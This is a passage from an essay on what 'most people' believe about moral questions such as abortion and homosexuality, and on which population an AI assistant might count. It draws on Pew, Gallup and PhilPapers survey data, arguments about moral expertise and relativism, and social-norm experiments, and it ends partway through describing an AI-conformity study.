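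Chile shows the effect within one country. In the 2018 survey that IHSN catalogues, 34% of Chileans answered "never" and 58% answered between 1 and 4. Someone who thinks abortion is justifiable only after rape might well pick 2 or 3. That view is clear, but whether it counts as thinking abortion "is wrong" depends on what one means by the question.

Whether a majority exists can also depend on how analysts treat non-answers. In Ukraine, 11% of respondents said they didn't know, according to IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). Those who answered from 1 to 4 made up 47% of all respondents but 54% of those who gave a number. Leaving out non-answers therefore creates a Ukrainian majority against abortion, and many published tables routinely leave them out.

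### Wrong and illegal

Gallup's opening clause about legality is meant to separate moral judgments from legal ones, which can differ. In a Pew survey that The Washington Times (2022) reported, 48% of American adults said abortion should be legal in some circumstances where it is morally wrong.

An assistant that looks up "public opinion on abortion" will probably find a poll about legality, since those are more common. The Fulcrum reports that 60% of Americans told Pew in January 2026 that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Only a slight majority, 52%, raised no moral objection to abortion by Pew's March 2025 count, but one could easily use the legality figure to claim that most Americans have no moral objection.

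Legality questions also have wording problems. Hogenboom-Jones, in *Dobbs' Lasting Impact on Abortion*, reports that 48% of Americans told Gallup in May 2026 that abortion should be legal in all or most circumstances, twelve points below Pew's figure. Gallup first asks whether abortion should be legal in "any", "certain" or no circumstances, then asks those who chose "certain" whether they mean most circumstances or a few.

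Treating opinions about law as opinions about morality could mislead even more about the world. Ipsos's *Support for legal status of abortion growing in Latin America* found in 2021 that on average seven in ten adults across 27 countries wanted abortion permitted, 46% whenever a woman wants one and 24% in certain circumstances such as rape. That seems to conflict with Pew's 2013 finding that a median of 56% called abortion morally unacceptable. The polls covered different countries, and Ipsos used an online platform, which misses people without internet access. But both findings could be accurate, because a person who would permit abortion only after rape belongs to Ipsos's seven in ten and could also call abortion morally unacceptable.

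### Reluctant respondents and shifting opinion

A survey records what people are willing to tell an interviewer. In India, 14% of respondents gave no usable answer when Pew asked about homosexuality, compared with 3% on affairs and 5% on abortion. Some of that 14% may not have had a view, but others probably had one and preferred not to share it with a stranger.

The method of interviewing also varies by country. Pew interviewed people in their homes in India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Turkey, by telephone in most of Europe, and mainly online in the United States. Of the six countries where a majority condemns homosexuality, five were surveyed face to face and the sixth, South Korea, by telephone. Nigerian law punishes same-sex relationships, so a Nigerian who approves of them has good reason not to tell an interviewer. Pew warns against careless comparison between survey methods and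 finds that their effect is negligible on some questions and pronounced on others. Reticence seems very unlikely to account for the whole gap between 5% and 96%, but it could account for a few points, which is enough to make or lose a majority on a divided question in a large country.

The date of a survey also matters. In 2013, 59% of Kenyans told Pew that divorce was morally unacceptable, but in 2025 30% did. In India the share rose from 53% to 65%, so an assistant can't correct for old data by assuming that everyone has become more permissive. Pew's two surveys were twelve years apart, and most countries have no comparable data from the years between.

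In Gallup's annual series, 56% of Americans called abortion morally wrong in 2009. By 2024 only 37% did, and 54% called it acceptable, a majority too small to be sure of in a poll of Gallup's size. In 2026 neither answer has a majority. Within 17 years, "most Americans think abortion is wrong" went from true to plainly false, while "most Americans think abortion is acceptable" was probably true for a while and no longer is. The change isn't steady either. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* lists five behaviors, including gambling and birth control, whose acceptance fell by six to nine points in the past year. If a language model learned its figures from several years of news coverage, its training data included all of these majorities, mostly without dates.

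### Should "most people" mean the world?

A global majority is attractive because it favours no nation. If "most people" means most of the world's adults, an assistant's users in Lagos and Oslo get the same answer, and neither group is given another country's opinion as if it were humanity's. On Bach's view, this reading also matches the literal meaning of the words.

Weighting countries by population counts each Indian once, exactly as it does each Swede, though it gives large countries more influence over the result. India supplies about 40% of the people in Pew's 25 countries, so its opinion can outweigh that of a dozen others. In an unweighted mean of countries, one Swede carries as much weight as more than 130 Indians. Counting countries is reasonable for someone who wants to know how widely a view is spread across *societies*, but the answer should then mention countries, not people.

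The measurement objection is harder to answer. None of these surveys can establish a global majority on abortion, because one omits China, another lacks a usable question, and the data in all of them come from different dates. Defenders of a global count can reply that the problem varies by issue, and they are right about extramarital affairs. But the count works best when countries agree, and then the user would have heard the same thing about her own country. When countries disagree, she most needs to know who "people" are, but the estimate depends on weights and missing data that a short answer won't explain.

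A worldwide majority may also be no use to the church member, who wanted to know how her colleagues would react and learned nothing about that from the views of 8 billion people. A national figure would be the wrong answer to questions about humanity as a whole, such as whether any act is condemned everywhere or whether disapproval of homosexuality is only local. But people who ask an assistant about abortion are more often deciding how to vote, what to say to a relative or what to do themselves.

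### Should it mean the user's country?

For questions like these, using the national public has considerable advantages. Its opinion is measured much better than world opinion, at least in some places. Gallup has asked Americans nearly the same question about abortion 26 times, and it publishes the sample size and margin of error. People in one country also live under the same laws, vote in the same elections, use the same hospitals and courts, and have to put up with one another's opinions in a way that Swedes and Indonesians do not.

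National opinion is measured better in the United States than in the world as a whole, though. Pew has measured Kenyan opinion on divorce only twice, twelve years apart, and many countries have no such surveys. An assistant that reports the majority view in the user's country will therefore have solid figures for Americans, sparse ones for Kenyans and nothing recent for many other users. If it uses American polls for that last group without saying so, it reintroduces the favouritism that the global count avoids. It also has to know which country the user is in.

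Critics rightly point out that national figures hide division. Evans and Corichi's 47% figure on abortion in the United States combines 71% among Republicans and 24% among Democrats, counting those who lean towards each party. Few people live among others who split 47 to 52. An assistant can easily fix this by adding a clause with the breakdown, which the same survey usually provides, but there is no comparable fix for the global figure.

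The other common objection to counting a national majority is that borders have no special moral authority. Fifteen percent of Germans and 32% of Poles call abortion unacceptable, but crossing from one country to the other doesn't change whether it is wrong. The objection applies equally to counting the world's majority, which can't settle whether abortion is wrong either. It matters only if a listener treats a report of what most people believe as a judgment of what is right, which would be a mistake with any population.

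If the reason for choosing a nation is that its members share laws, however, the same reason may favor choosing a state instead. U.S. states set their own abortion laws. Thirteen ban abortion with few exceptions, as Hogenboom-Jones notes, and others permit it widely. An American who asks what "most people" think because her state is about to hold a referendum on abortion shares the relevant law with the people of her state, and the national figure could easily be on the other side of 50% from theirs. Gallup's 1,001 interviews are too few to measure opinion in her state, since they average about 20 per state.

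## Moral philosophers as the reference population

Moral philosophers are a tiny fraction of any public, and they aren't who people mean by "most people" in casual conversation. But they study moral questions for a living, so an assistant reporting a consensus might give their agreement more weight than other people's, as it would with cardiologists on a question about the heart.

### Who answered the PhilPapers Survey

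The fullest figures come from the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online from mid-October to mid-November of that year. They invited 7,685 philosophers, about 6,100 of whom were regular faculty in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other 1,573 worked elsewhere, and Bourget and Chalmers invited them only if they had published in English, because they had too little information about philosophers who hadn't.

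Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey. More than half of them (1,004) worked in the United States and another 203 in the United Kingdom, compared with 12 in Brazil and 6 in South Africa. The published table includes any respondents working in India or Nigeria among the 44 it lists as "other".

The survey's respondents were also philosophers in general. Their most common specialties were epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and metaphysics, with normative ethics third, so an assistant that cites the survey for what "moral philosophers" think is describing the wrong group.

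All respondents answered 40 main questions, including one on eating animals and one on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Bourget and Chalmers assigned each of 60 further questions, including ones on abortion and capital punishment, to a random sixth of respondents and made it optional for the rest.

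The table gives the results from *Survey Results* on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. Respondents could "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the headline percentages add the two together, so a philosopher who is certain counts the same as one who is barely inclined. Those who endorsed several answers count under each. The total excludes anyone who skipped a question or felt they weren't familiar enough with it.

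| Question | Accept or lean toward | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion (first trimester, no special circumstances) | permissible 81.7%, impermissible 13.1% | 1,122 |
| Capital punishment | impermissible 75.1%, permissible 17.7% | 1,122 |
| Eating animals and animal products | both permissible 48.0%, only products 26.5%, neither 18.4% | 1,764 |
| Trolley problem | switch 63.4%, don't switch 13.3% | 1,736 |

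A large majority of the philosophers surveyed said abortion is permissible, and that majority doesn't depend on those who volunteered for extra questions. The share is 78% when the total includes the 58 people who skipped the question or felt unfamiliar with it. It was 79% among the sixth of respondents randomly assigned the question, and 78% after weighting that group to match the profession's mix of genders and specialties. Bourget and Chalmers couldn't correct for nonrespondents' unknown traits, such as religion.

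About 45% of respondents think eating animals is impermissible and 48% think it is permissible, so it is false to say that most philosophers hold either view.

### What the ethics specialists think

Bourget and Chalmers also compared specialists with the rest of the philosophers, leaving out "other" answers, and reported the statistically significant differences. A minority of applied ethicists (41%) thought it permissible to eat both animals and animal products, compared with a majority of other philosophers (55%). On the trolley problem, 88% of specialists in normative ethics would switch, compared with 82% of the rest.

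A later survey asked 364 philosophers, about nine in ten of whom worked in some area of ethics, whether abortion and capital punishment should be legal. It recruited through two philosophy blogs, so its sample is weaker. Among those with a view, 91% wanted abortion legal in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third. Of those who specialized in punishment, 85% wanted capital punishment illegal.

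That fall from 91% to 51% shows the risk in retelling such results. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* restricts the abortion question to the first trimester with "no special circumstances". *What Philosophers Believe*, a summary on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported the much weaker claim that 81.7% think abortion is "sometimes permissible". A philosopher who would allow abortion only after rape agrees that it is sometimes permissible but would have had to answer "impermissible" in the survey.

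### When philosophers and the public disagree

In the 25 countries Pew surveyed, about 60% of people called abortion morally unacceptable, weighted by population. So "most people think abortion is wrong" and "most philosophers think abortion is permissible" can both be true. Some of the gap is due to Pew's wording, which didn't specify a stage of pregnancy. The contrast is also smaller within the United States, where neither answer had a majority in Gallup's latest poll.

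Bioethicists, like philosophers, differ from the American public, but they aren't always more permissive. In *Bioethicists Today*, a survey of people who work on the ethics of medicine and biology, bioethicists were more likely than the public to think abortion is ethically permissible but less likely to think paying organ donors is. An assistant therefore can't estimate expert opinion by assuming that experts are always more permissive than the public.

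When the two populations disagree, someone has to decide whether the philosophers' view deserves more weight or is simply the view of another group.

### The argument for moral expertise

Peter Singer defended moral philosophers' authority in *Moral Experts* (1972), at a time when prominent colleagues such as A. J. Ayer denied that they had any. Singer argued that someone who knows the moral concepts, can spot a bad argument, and has time to gather the facts and think about moral questions full-time should reach sound conclusions more often than someone without these advantages.

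Singer was writing about the individual philosopher. To get from there to a poll, the argument has to run like this:

1. Training in moral philosophy makes people better at moral reasoning.
2. People who reason better about morality make more accurate moral judgments.
3. If each member of a group tends to judge accurately, the majority's view is evidence of what is right.

Later defenders often claim less. Bernward Gesang, in *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?* (2010), calls moral philosophers "semi-experts". Even a modest advantage could be enough for the argument, though, because majority voting in a large group magnifies small advantages. The Marquis de Condorcet proved this in the eighteenth century. If 101 judges each have a 55% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 judges, it is right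 more than 99.9% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if each judge has a 45% chance of being right, a majority of the 1,001 is almost certain to be wrong. We can't tell from a poll which case applies, so the argument depends entirely on the claims about training and accuracy.

### Does training improve moral reasoning?

One test is whether philosophers avoid mistakes that other people make. The order in which someone reads two moral puzzles doesn't affect the right answer to either, so it shouldn't affect a skilled reasoner's answers. For *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave hypothetical cases in varying orders to people with graduate degrees in philosophy, other academics and non-academics. The cases included switching a trolley to save five people and the footbridge case, in which the only way to save the five is to push a man to his death.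 Order shifted the answers of all three groups by similar amounts.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that time to reflect didn't reduce order and framing effects on philosophers' moral judgments. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider the case under different descriptions before answering. Philosophers who said they were experts on the very issue were just as susceptible.

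Bourget and Chalmers found the same effect in their survey. Excluding "other" answers, 89% of respondents who saw the trolley question first said one should switch, compared with 77.5% of those who saw the footbridge question first. (One published table reverses these columns, but the text and a more detailed table both show the direction given here.) The shift came from people who refused to push, of whom 84% would switch if they saw the trolley question first but only 67% if they saw the footbridge question first. A likely explanation is that someone who has just refused to kill one person to save five feels some pressure to be consistent.

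This order effect seems to be only a limited problem for defenders of expertise. In the PhilPapers figures, a large majority would switch in either order, so the effect changes only the size of the majority. A shift of 12 points could easily reverse the result on a question as close as eating meat, but effects this strong seem to be rare. Bourget and Chalmers tested nine other pairs of related questions in both orders and found no significant effect in any.

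The comparison with laypeople is a bigger problem for Singer's argument, which requires philosophers to reason *better*, and on this test they did not. A defender can reply that philosophers' skill lies in building and criticizing arguments over months, which a snap verdict on a trolley case doesn't draw on. That seems right to a degree, but a report of philosophers' opinion based on a survey with at least 50 questions consists mostly of quick answers. Those answers are better than snap verdicts only where the respondent had already thought the question through.

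Other research looks at how ethicists behave. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011), an early draft of a study by Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments on eight matters, including voting, vegetarianism, charitable giving and answering students' emails. In the later version, Schwitzgebel (2014) reports that ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some of these, such as eating meat and giving to charity, but did not behave unequivocally better on any. This is weak evidence about their reasoning, since people can judge well and act badly, but it does count against the idea that studying ethics improves a person's moral sense in all areas.

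### The missing independent check

Even if training makes philosophers more careful, it is harder to establish that care makes their judgments more accurate, because nobody has a separate way to look up the answers. Sarah McGrath presses this point in her work, including *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008). A person who knows no meteorology can still test a weather forecaster by counting how often it rains when she said it would. To test a moral philosopher this way, we would need to know which acts are wrong, and we can only consult our own moral judgment or somebody else's. A reader who is sure that abortion is wrong can take the 82% as evidence that philosophers are unreliable.

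Anyone can check whether a moral argument is valid, whether its factual claims are true, and whether its author contradicts herself elsewhere. Philosophers are probably better than most people at spotting invalid reasoning and contradictions, and removing such errors ought to help on average. But a valid argument is only as good as its assumptions, and the dispute over abortion is largely about assumptions, such as what moral status a fetus has.

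The claim that philosophers' training makes them more accurate also assumes that there is something to be accurate about. In the PhilPapers Survey, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned toward moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks, and 26% rejected it or leaned toward rejecting it. So about a quarter of the supposed experts would have to reject the most natural reading of the claim.

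### Selection and shared background

Condorcet's result also requires independent errors. People who share a background may share its mistakes, in which case a thousand of them provide far less evidence than a thousand independent judges would. About 80% of the PhilPapers respondents identified with the analytic tradition, the style of philosophy dominant in English-speaking universities, and only a fifth of those who gave a gender were women. *Bioethicists Today* found that bioethics is less diverse than the American population and even than other academic disciplines.

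Gender matters little for the abortion result, as the weighting shows, but religion matters a great deal. Only 19% of respondents were theists, a far smaller share than among the American public. The correlation between theism and calling abortion permissible was −0.65, among the strongest in the survey.

Invented figures can illustrate how strong this effect could be. Suppose 30% of theist philosophers and 94% of other philosophers think early abortion is permissible. If 19% of philosophers are theists, about 82% of the whole profession holds that view, as in the survey. If 80% were theists and each group kept its opinions, the total would be 43%, which is no longer a majority.

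A defender can say that this reverses cause and effect. Perhaps studying philosophy leads people to give up religious belief, which would explain the low share of theists. The survey can't settle this. Leaving out "other" answers, 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion endorsed theism, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The specialists may have chosen the field because they already believed, or they may have come to believe by studying the arguments. They were also much less likely to call abortion permissible. Anyone who gives weight to expertise has to decide whose expertise bears on abortion, and that decision affects the count.

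### Persistent disagreement

McGrath offers a further argument, which applies to philosophers individually. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no more reason to think that she is mistaken than that you are, you don't know that your view is correct. Ethicists are in this position on many of the questions they write about, so they don't know the answers to those questions.

McGrath's argument has less force, however, when one side greatly outnumbers the other. If nine of ten diners work out the same tip and the tenth gets a different figure, the nine can reasonably conclude that the tenth made a mistake. Philosophers divide about six to one on early abortion, so the argument is weaker there than on eating meat, where the sides are nearly equal. But agreement among philosophers is weaker evidence than agreement among the diners, who calculated separately, because philosophers share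 teachers, journals and a largely secular outlook.

Philosophers disagree more deeply about moral theory. In the PhilPapers Survey, 37% favored virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32% favored deontology, which starts from duties, and 31% favored consequentialism, which judges acts by their results (some chose more than one). This could strengthen the case for the majority view on abortion, since people with rival theories have reached the same verdict through different reasoning. But they may also have held the verdict first and fitted their theories to it. The survey is consistent with both readings.

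### Why this differs from scientific consensus

An assistant is right to present climate scientists' agreement about human-caused warming as a strong reason to believe in it. It shouldn't present philosophers' views on abortion the same way, but the difference isn't mainly in how many of them agree. In the blog-recruited survey, ethicists' agreement on allowing same-sex marriage was higher than some estimates of climate scientists' agreement on warming.

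Unlike moral philosophers, climate scientists have McGrath's independent check. Their theories predict measurements that other people can take, and a theory that keeps getting them wrong loses supporters, including some who wanted it to be true. The climate consensus also rests on the published studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews, not on a poll. Surveys of climate scientists only confirm that they accept what the evidence supports.

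Nothing comparable seems to move philosophers towards agreement. Among those who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, most views gained or lost less than two points in relative strength. This doesn't look like a field in which new evidence is resolving disagreements, though stable opinions aren't necessarily wrong.

Philosophers' moral views may also vary by country. Nobody has shown that philosophers in Lagos share the PhilPapers respondents' views on abortion, and the survey couldn't have shown it. Agreement across countries is easier to assume in physics, because physicists in Lagos and Oslo learn much the same material and we would expect them to agree about the melting point of lead.

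### Reporting philosophers' opinion accurately

An assistant can still cite the survey if it describes the results accurately. For abortion, it could say: "In a 2020 survey of academic philosophers, more than half of whom were in the United States, about 82% accepted or leaned toward the view that abortion in the first trimester, without special circumstances, is permissible." This wording names the population, keeps the restriction on the question, and makes clear that some respondents only leaned toward the view. If the user seems likely to rely on the figure, the assistant should add that fewer than a quarter of those invited took part. "Experts agree that abortion is permissible" omits all of this and makes the result sound like a scientific finding. "Most people think abortion is permissible" would be false if only philosophers were counted.

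There is a good case for reporting moral philosophers' views even if doing so settles nothing, and it doesn't depend on philosophers being more accurate than anyone else. Someone whose friends all find a view absurd can learn that many people who know the objections still hold it. A user who hears that philosophers are nearly evenly divided on eating meat learns that decades of argument haven't produced agreement, and can then read the arguments. A voter might also want to know that people who study punishment mostly oppose the death penalty, even if she then decides they are wrong.

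A user who is told what most ethicists think may feel she has to defer to them, as people are used to doing with experts on medicine and engineering. Giving the main argument on each side next to the percentage would help, because she could then assess the reasoning as well as the count. The figure also has to be relevant to the question she asked. A church member who asks what her colleagues think wouldn't learn that from a figure about philosophers, unless her colleagues are philosophers.

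## The user's own community as the reference population

The first reason to count a user's own community, such as a workplace, church or party, is that some questions are about that community. The church member who asked about her colleagues needed to know what the people in one office think.

### Norms a person has to live with

People deciding what to do often have to predict how others will respond. A woman in a strict congregation may lose friends if she has an abortion, and a teacher at a religious school may lose her job for defending one. Neither can estimate that risk from a national poll, because the people who could shun or fire them are a small and unusual part of the nation. A man about to meet his fiancée's parents has less at stake, but he can't predict their reactions from a national poll either.

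Members of a tradition may also want to know what others who share their starting points have concluded. A Catholic who believes that God gives every person a soul won't learn much from the PhilPapers respondents about what that belief implies, because few of them were theists.

These two reasons can favor different groups. The church member is worried about her colleagues, so the relevant group is her office. If she were curious about what her faith implies, it would be her church. The assistant should choose which group to count based on why she wants the answer.

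### When a group's standards decide what is wrong

So far, local opinion has been only a fact that a person takes into account, but some moral relativists give a group's standards a larger role. Gilbert Harman argued in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975) that when we say someone ought to do something, we presuppose an agreement shared by the speaker, the audience and the person concerned. They agree only in the sense that each intends to follow certain rules on the understanding that the others intend to as well.

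Harman's evidence was that most people think harming someone is worse than refusing to help. He thought a bargain between the strong and the weak would produce this pattern. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the strong would do most of the helping and get little back, so they agree only to a weaker duty to help.

He later compared wrongness to motion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to her seat but moving relative to the track, and nobody can say whether she is moving without choosing a frame of reference. Similarly, an abortion could be wrong relative to one moral framework and permissible relative to another, with no further fact about which framework is correct.

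David Wong, in *Natural Moralities* (2006), accepts that there is more than one true morality but denies that every morality is acceptable. A morality has to make cooperation possible among creatures with human needs, and rules that fail to do this are inadequate no matter who believes in them. Wong thinks a morality centered on community and one centered on individual rights can both meet this standard.

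If either view is right, an assistant that described the standards of the user's group would come close to giving a first-order moral answer. But polls measure opinions, and a group's opinions can differ from its standards. Most members of a chess club could be wrong about when a player may castle. Similarly, the parties to Harman's agreement might all intend to follow a rule against killing the innocent and still misjudge what it implies about an early fetus. For Wong, a whole community can be wrong about whether its rules serve their purpose. So even a relativist should treat a poll of the community as only fallible evidence of its standards.

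Relativists also have to say whose standards apply. David Lyons, in *Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence* (1976), distinguished judging an act by the standards of the group of the person who acts from judging it by the standards of the group of the person who judges. Suppose a woman in Lagos asks an assistant whether her cousin in Oslo did wrong by having an abortion. The assistant would apply the standards of the cousin's group on the first version and those of the questioner's group on the second. Harman requires an agreement shared by everyone involved, which may not exist if the cousins live by different rules. The assistant would also be guessing if it took the relevant groups to be Norwegians and Nigerians, since both women may belong to the same church.

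### Several memberships, and members who disagree

The same difficulty arises even without relativism, because everyone belongs to several groups. Gallup's May 2026 poll found that 56% of women and 18% of Republicans called abortion morally acceptable. If an assistant tells a Republican woman that most people in her community find abortion acceptable, the claim is true of women but far from true of Republicans. Averaging the two figures doesn't help, because Republican women could be close to either one. Only a survey that counts them separately can show which.

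The assistant could choose the group the user mentioned, but people mention groups for many reasons. Someone may bring up her church because she has just left it.

Saying "your community thinks abortion is wrong" can make a member who disagrees sound like an outsider, even if two-fifths of the group agree with her. Crude versions of relativism have a related problem. If the majority's opinion settled what was wrong, anyone trying to reform a group would be mistaken by definition until she had persuaded the majority. Harman and Wong can avoid this, because a reformer can argue from rules the group already accepts or show that its rules serve it badly. Telling the reformer that most members disagree doesn't rebut either argument.

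### What surveys show inside religious groups

American religious groups differ on abortion, though not entirely in line with their reputations. Evans and Corichi found that 60% of Protestants and 55% of Catholics called abortion morally wrong in Pew's March 2025 survey. The detailed tables in Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on the morality of married people having an affair* show that 23% of religiously unaffiliated Americans, 21% of Jews and 11% of atheists said the same.

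Only a thin majority of Catholics called abortion wrong. About a fifth of American adults are Catholic, so the sample of 3,605 probably included around 700 Catholics, which gives a margin of error of about four points. The Catholic Church condemns abortion outright, so an assistant that inferred Catholics' opinions from doctrine would miss the 44% who did not call it wrong.

Groups better known for opposing abortion also contain large minorities who disagree. PRRI (2026), a survey by an American institute that polls on religion and politics, asked about the law instead of morality. It found majority support for keeping abortion legal in all or most cases in all but four major religious groups: Jehovah's Witnesses, white evangelical Protestants (27% support), Latter-day Saints (31%) and Hispanic Protestants (40%). The generalization "Evangelicals want abortion banned" is therefore wrong for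 about one in four white evangelicals.

Support for legal abortion also falls as religious attendance rises. National Catholic Reporter gives PRRI's figures as 32% among Americans who attend services at least weekly, 61% among those who go monthly or a few times a year, and 76% among those who seldom or never go. These figures cover all faiths, but they suggest that the majority view among "people in your church" may reverse depending on whether the phrase means everyone who identifies with the church or only those who attend every week.

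A group's views on whether something is wrong can also differ from its views on whether it should be legal. Pew Research Center found in January 2026 that 57% of Catholics wanted abortion legal in all or most cases. If Catholic opinion hadn't changed since March 2025, at least 12% of Catholics thought abortion was wrong and still wanted it legal. "Most Catholics think abortion is wrong" and "most Catholics want abortion legal" can both be true, so an assistant that reports only one can seriously mislead the user.

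For smaller faiths, the main problem is that surveys interview too few members. A group that makes up 2% of adults would contribute about 72 people to a sample of 3,605, with a margin of error of roughly 12 points when opinion is evenly split. Larger surveys only partly solve this. PRRI's *New 50-State Survey Data* (2026) draws on more than 22,000 interviews, and Religion News Service reports that it found 54% of Muslims favored legal abortion in all or most cases. But Muslims are roughly 1% of American adults, so that figure may be based on about 220 people, too few to establish that a majority of Muslims held this view.

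Researchers can get around this by recruiting extra members of a small group. Christian Today's *White evangelicals more likely than other religious groups to oppose abortion* describes a 2022 survey by the Institute for Social Policy and Understanding in which 807 of 2,159 respondents were Muslim. In that survey, 56% of Muslims favored legal abortion. But such surveys are expensive and rare, and this one is four years old and measured views only on the law.

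Combining memberships uses up a sample even faster. Gallup asks about 750 people whether abortion is morally acceptable. If three in ten are Republicans and half of those are women, about 110 Republican women remain, or around two per state. Nobody polls a single parish or office at all, so an assistant that reports what people there think is extrapolating from a larger group, however precise it sounds. (How well language models represent such groups is a separate question.)

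Extrapolating from the same religion in another country is especially risky. Evans and colleagues found that most Christians in the United States, and in the African and Latin American countries surveyed, called abortion morally wrong. In Europe the share ranged from 40% in Spain to 7% in Sweden, about the same as among American atheists. Ninety-three percent of Muslims in Indonesia called it wrong, compared with a third in Israel. Most religiously unaffiliated people in Brazil and South Africa called it wrong too. An assistant can infer very little about local opinion from a remembered fact such as "the user is Christian" until it also knows the country.

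### The same percentage with a different group attached

If people respond to some groups more than others, an assistant's choice of group would matter even if it had good figures for every group and they were all the same. Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius (2008), in *A Room with a Viewpoint*, tested whether people respond this way, using signs that asked hotel guests to reuse their towels.

"A Room with a Viewpoint" reports two experiments in a midsized hotel in the American Southwest, where guests weren't told that they were in a study. In the first, 35.1% of guests reused a towel when the sign mentioned only the environment, and 44.1% did when it added that almost 75% of guests took part. In the second, each room got one of five signs. Four gave nearly the same participation rate, about 75%, but each attributed it to a different group. Room attendants recorded whether guests reused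 at least one towel on their first eligible day.

| Group named on the sign | Guests who reused a towel |
|---|---|
| None (environment only) | 37.2% |
| Men and women | 40.9% |
| Fellow citizens | 43.5% |
| Hotel guests | 44.0% |
| Guests who stayed in the same room | 49.3% |

Fifty-three other people rated how important each identity was to them on a scale from 1 to 7. Being a citizen, a man or woman, or someone who cares about the environment averaged 5.12. Being a guest in a particular room averaged 1.96, the lowest of all, even though the sign that named this group worked best. Goldstein and his colleagues suggest that people follow the norms of those who were in the same circumstances, even if they don't identify with them.

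The evidence for the room effect is weaker than it looks in the table. Goldstein and colleagues compared the same-room sign with the other three norm signs combined (42.8%), and the difference was barely significant. The same-room sign led the hotel-guest sign alone by 5.3 points, which could easily be chance with roughly 330 guests per sign.

Replications have given mixed results. Bohner and Schlüter (2014), in *A room with a viewpoint revisited*, repeated the towel-reuse test in two German hotels (724 and 204 observations). Reuse was high whichever sign guests saw, the norm messages did no better than the standard environmental one, and naming the room instead of the hotel had no consistent effect. Pacific Standard's *How Can Hotels Get People to Reuse Dirty Towels?* describes another study in which the same-room message worked best, with guests using about 1.05 towels per person per day.

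Reusing a towel is also a behavior rather than an opinion, and the stakes are low, so none of these experiments shows that moral opinions respond the same way. They do give some reason to doubt that an identity is always the most influential label. "Women who have faced this decision" might sway a user more than "people of your faith", and an assistant that picks either phrase may be influencing her even when its percentage is accurate.

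### Misjudging the neighbors

Research in Saudi Arabia suggests that people can be badly wrong about what their own community believes, so they may need an assistant to tell them. For *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in sessions of about 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the others in his session.

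The men said anonymously, on their phones, whether they agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, and then guessed how many others in the room agreed. The closest guess won a $20 gift card. In fact 87% agreed, but the average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men underestimated the number in their own session.

The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true result for their session. Afterwards every man chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. The sign-up rate was 23.5% among men who saw no result and 32.0% among those who did. The increase came from men who had underestimated support, whose sign-up rate went from 21.4% to 33.5%. The rate hardly changed among the other men, although the difference between the two effects was not statistically significant.

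Three to five months later, Bursztyn and colleagues reached 381 of the men again by phone. Of those who had seen the true figure, 16.2% said their wives had since applied for a job outside the home, compared with 5.8% of the rest. For interviews, the shares were 5.8% and 1.1%. Employment outside the home differed less, at 9.4% and 7.4%, and that difference could be chance.

The men may have misjudged each other because they rarely talked about the subject. In a separate national survey, those who seldom discussed it with male friends and relatives misjudged others by much more than those who discussed it often. The men's stated support seems to have been sincere, since a method that hides each respondent's answer put national support at 80%, close to the 82% who agreed when asked directly.

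*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later study of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely replicates the underestimation. But it finds markedly different patterns for questions about how a mother's job affects her family, so people who misjudge their community on one question may not misjudge it the same way on a closely related one.

When an assistant reports opinion in the user's own community, the size of the share matters as much as the choice of group. The average man already guessed that a majority of the room agreed with him, so "Most men in your neighborhood support this" would have told him nothing new. Learning that 87% of them did corrected his mistake. A local report can therefore be useful even to someone who knows the community well, but only if it includes a number.

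An inaccurate report could do the opposite. Bursztyn and his colleagues gave out only true figures, so they didn't test this, but their explanation implies it. If men hold back because they expect disapproval, an assistant that confirms the expectation gives them another reason to stay quiet, and their silence misleads other men. A language model is especially prone to this mistake because it learns from what people write, and opinions people keep to themselves will be scarce in its training data.

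### Moving toward the majority's verdict

Two studies from 2026 look directly at moral judgment. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) used 135 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of the 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas and rated their confidence. Some then saw how the forum's users had split, but not their arguments, and everyone judged again.

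Chen and colleagues counted a judgment as weakened if the participant changed the verdict or became less confident in it. That happened in 5.3% of cases in the control group, which saw no opinions, and in 15.9% among people who saw the split. The rate was 27.3% among those who learned that they were in the minority and 7.9% among those in the majority. Seeing the split could also make people more confident. Among judgments with room for more confidence, 25.9% strengthened, compared with 8.6% in the control group.

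The participants had no special tie to the forum, and a few complained that Reddit users weren't representative. Even so, a bare count from someone else's community changed some participants' judgments. Chen and colleagues measured only the immediate change, and they caution that popularity doesn't make a moral judgment correct. Nobody knows whether the new judgments were better than the old ones or whether they lasted.

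The other study, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026), compared human pressure with pressure from a supposed AI. Its 165 participants, all in Moscow, answered 18 trolley-type dilemmas. One group answered on a video call with six actors who all gave the same scripted answers. Two other groups heard a synthesized voice that they took for an AI. One of these groups heard only answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning with each answer. A control group answered with no outside influence.

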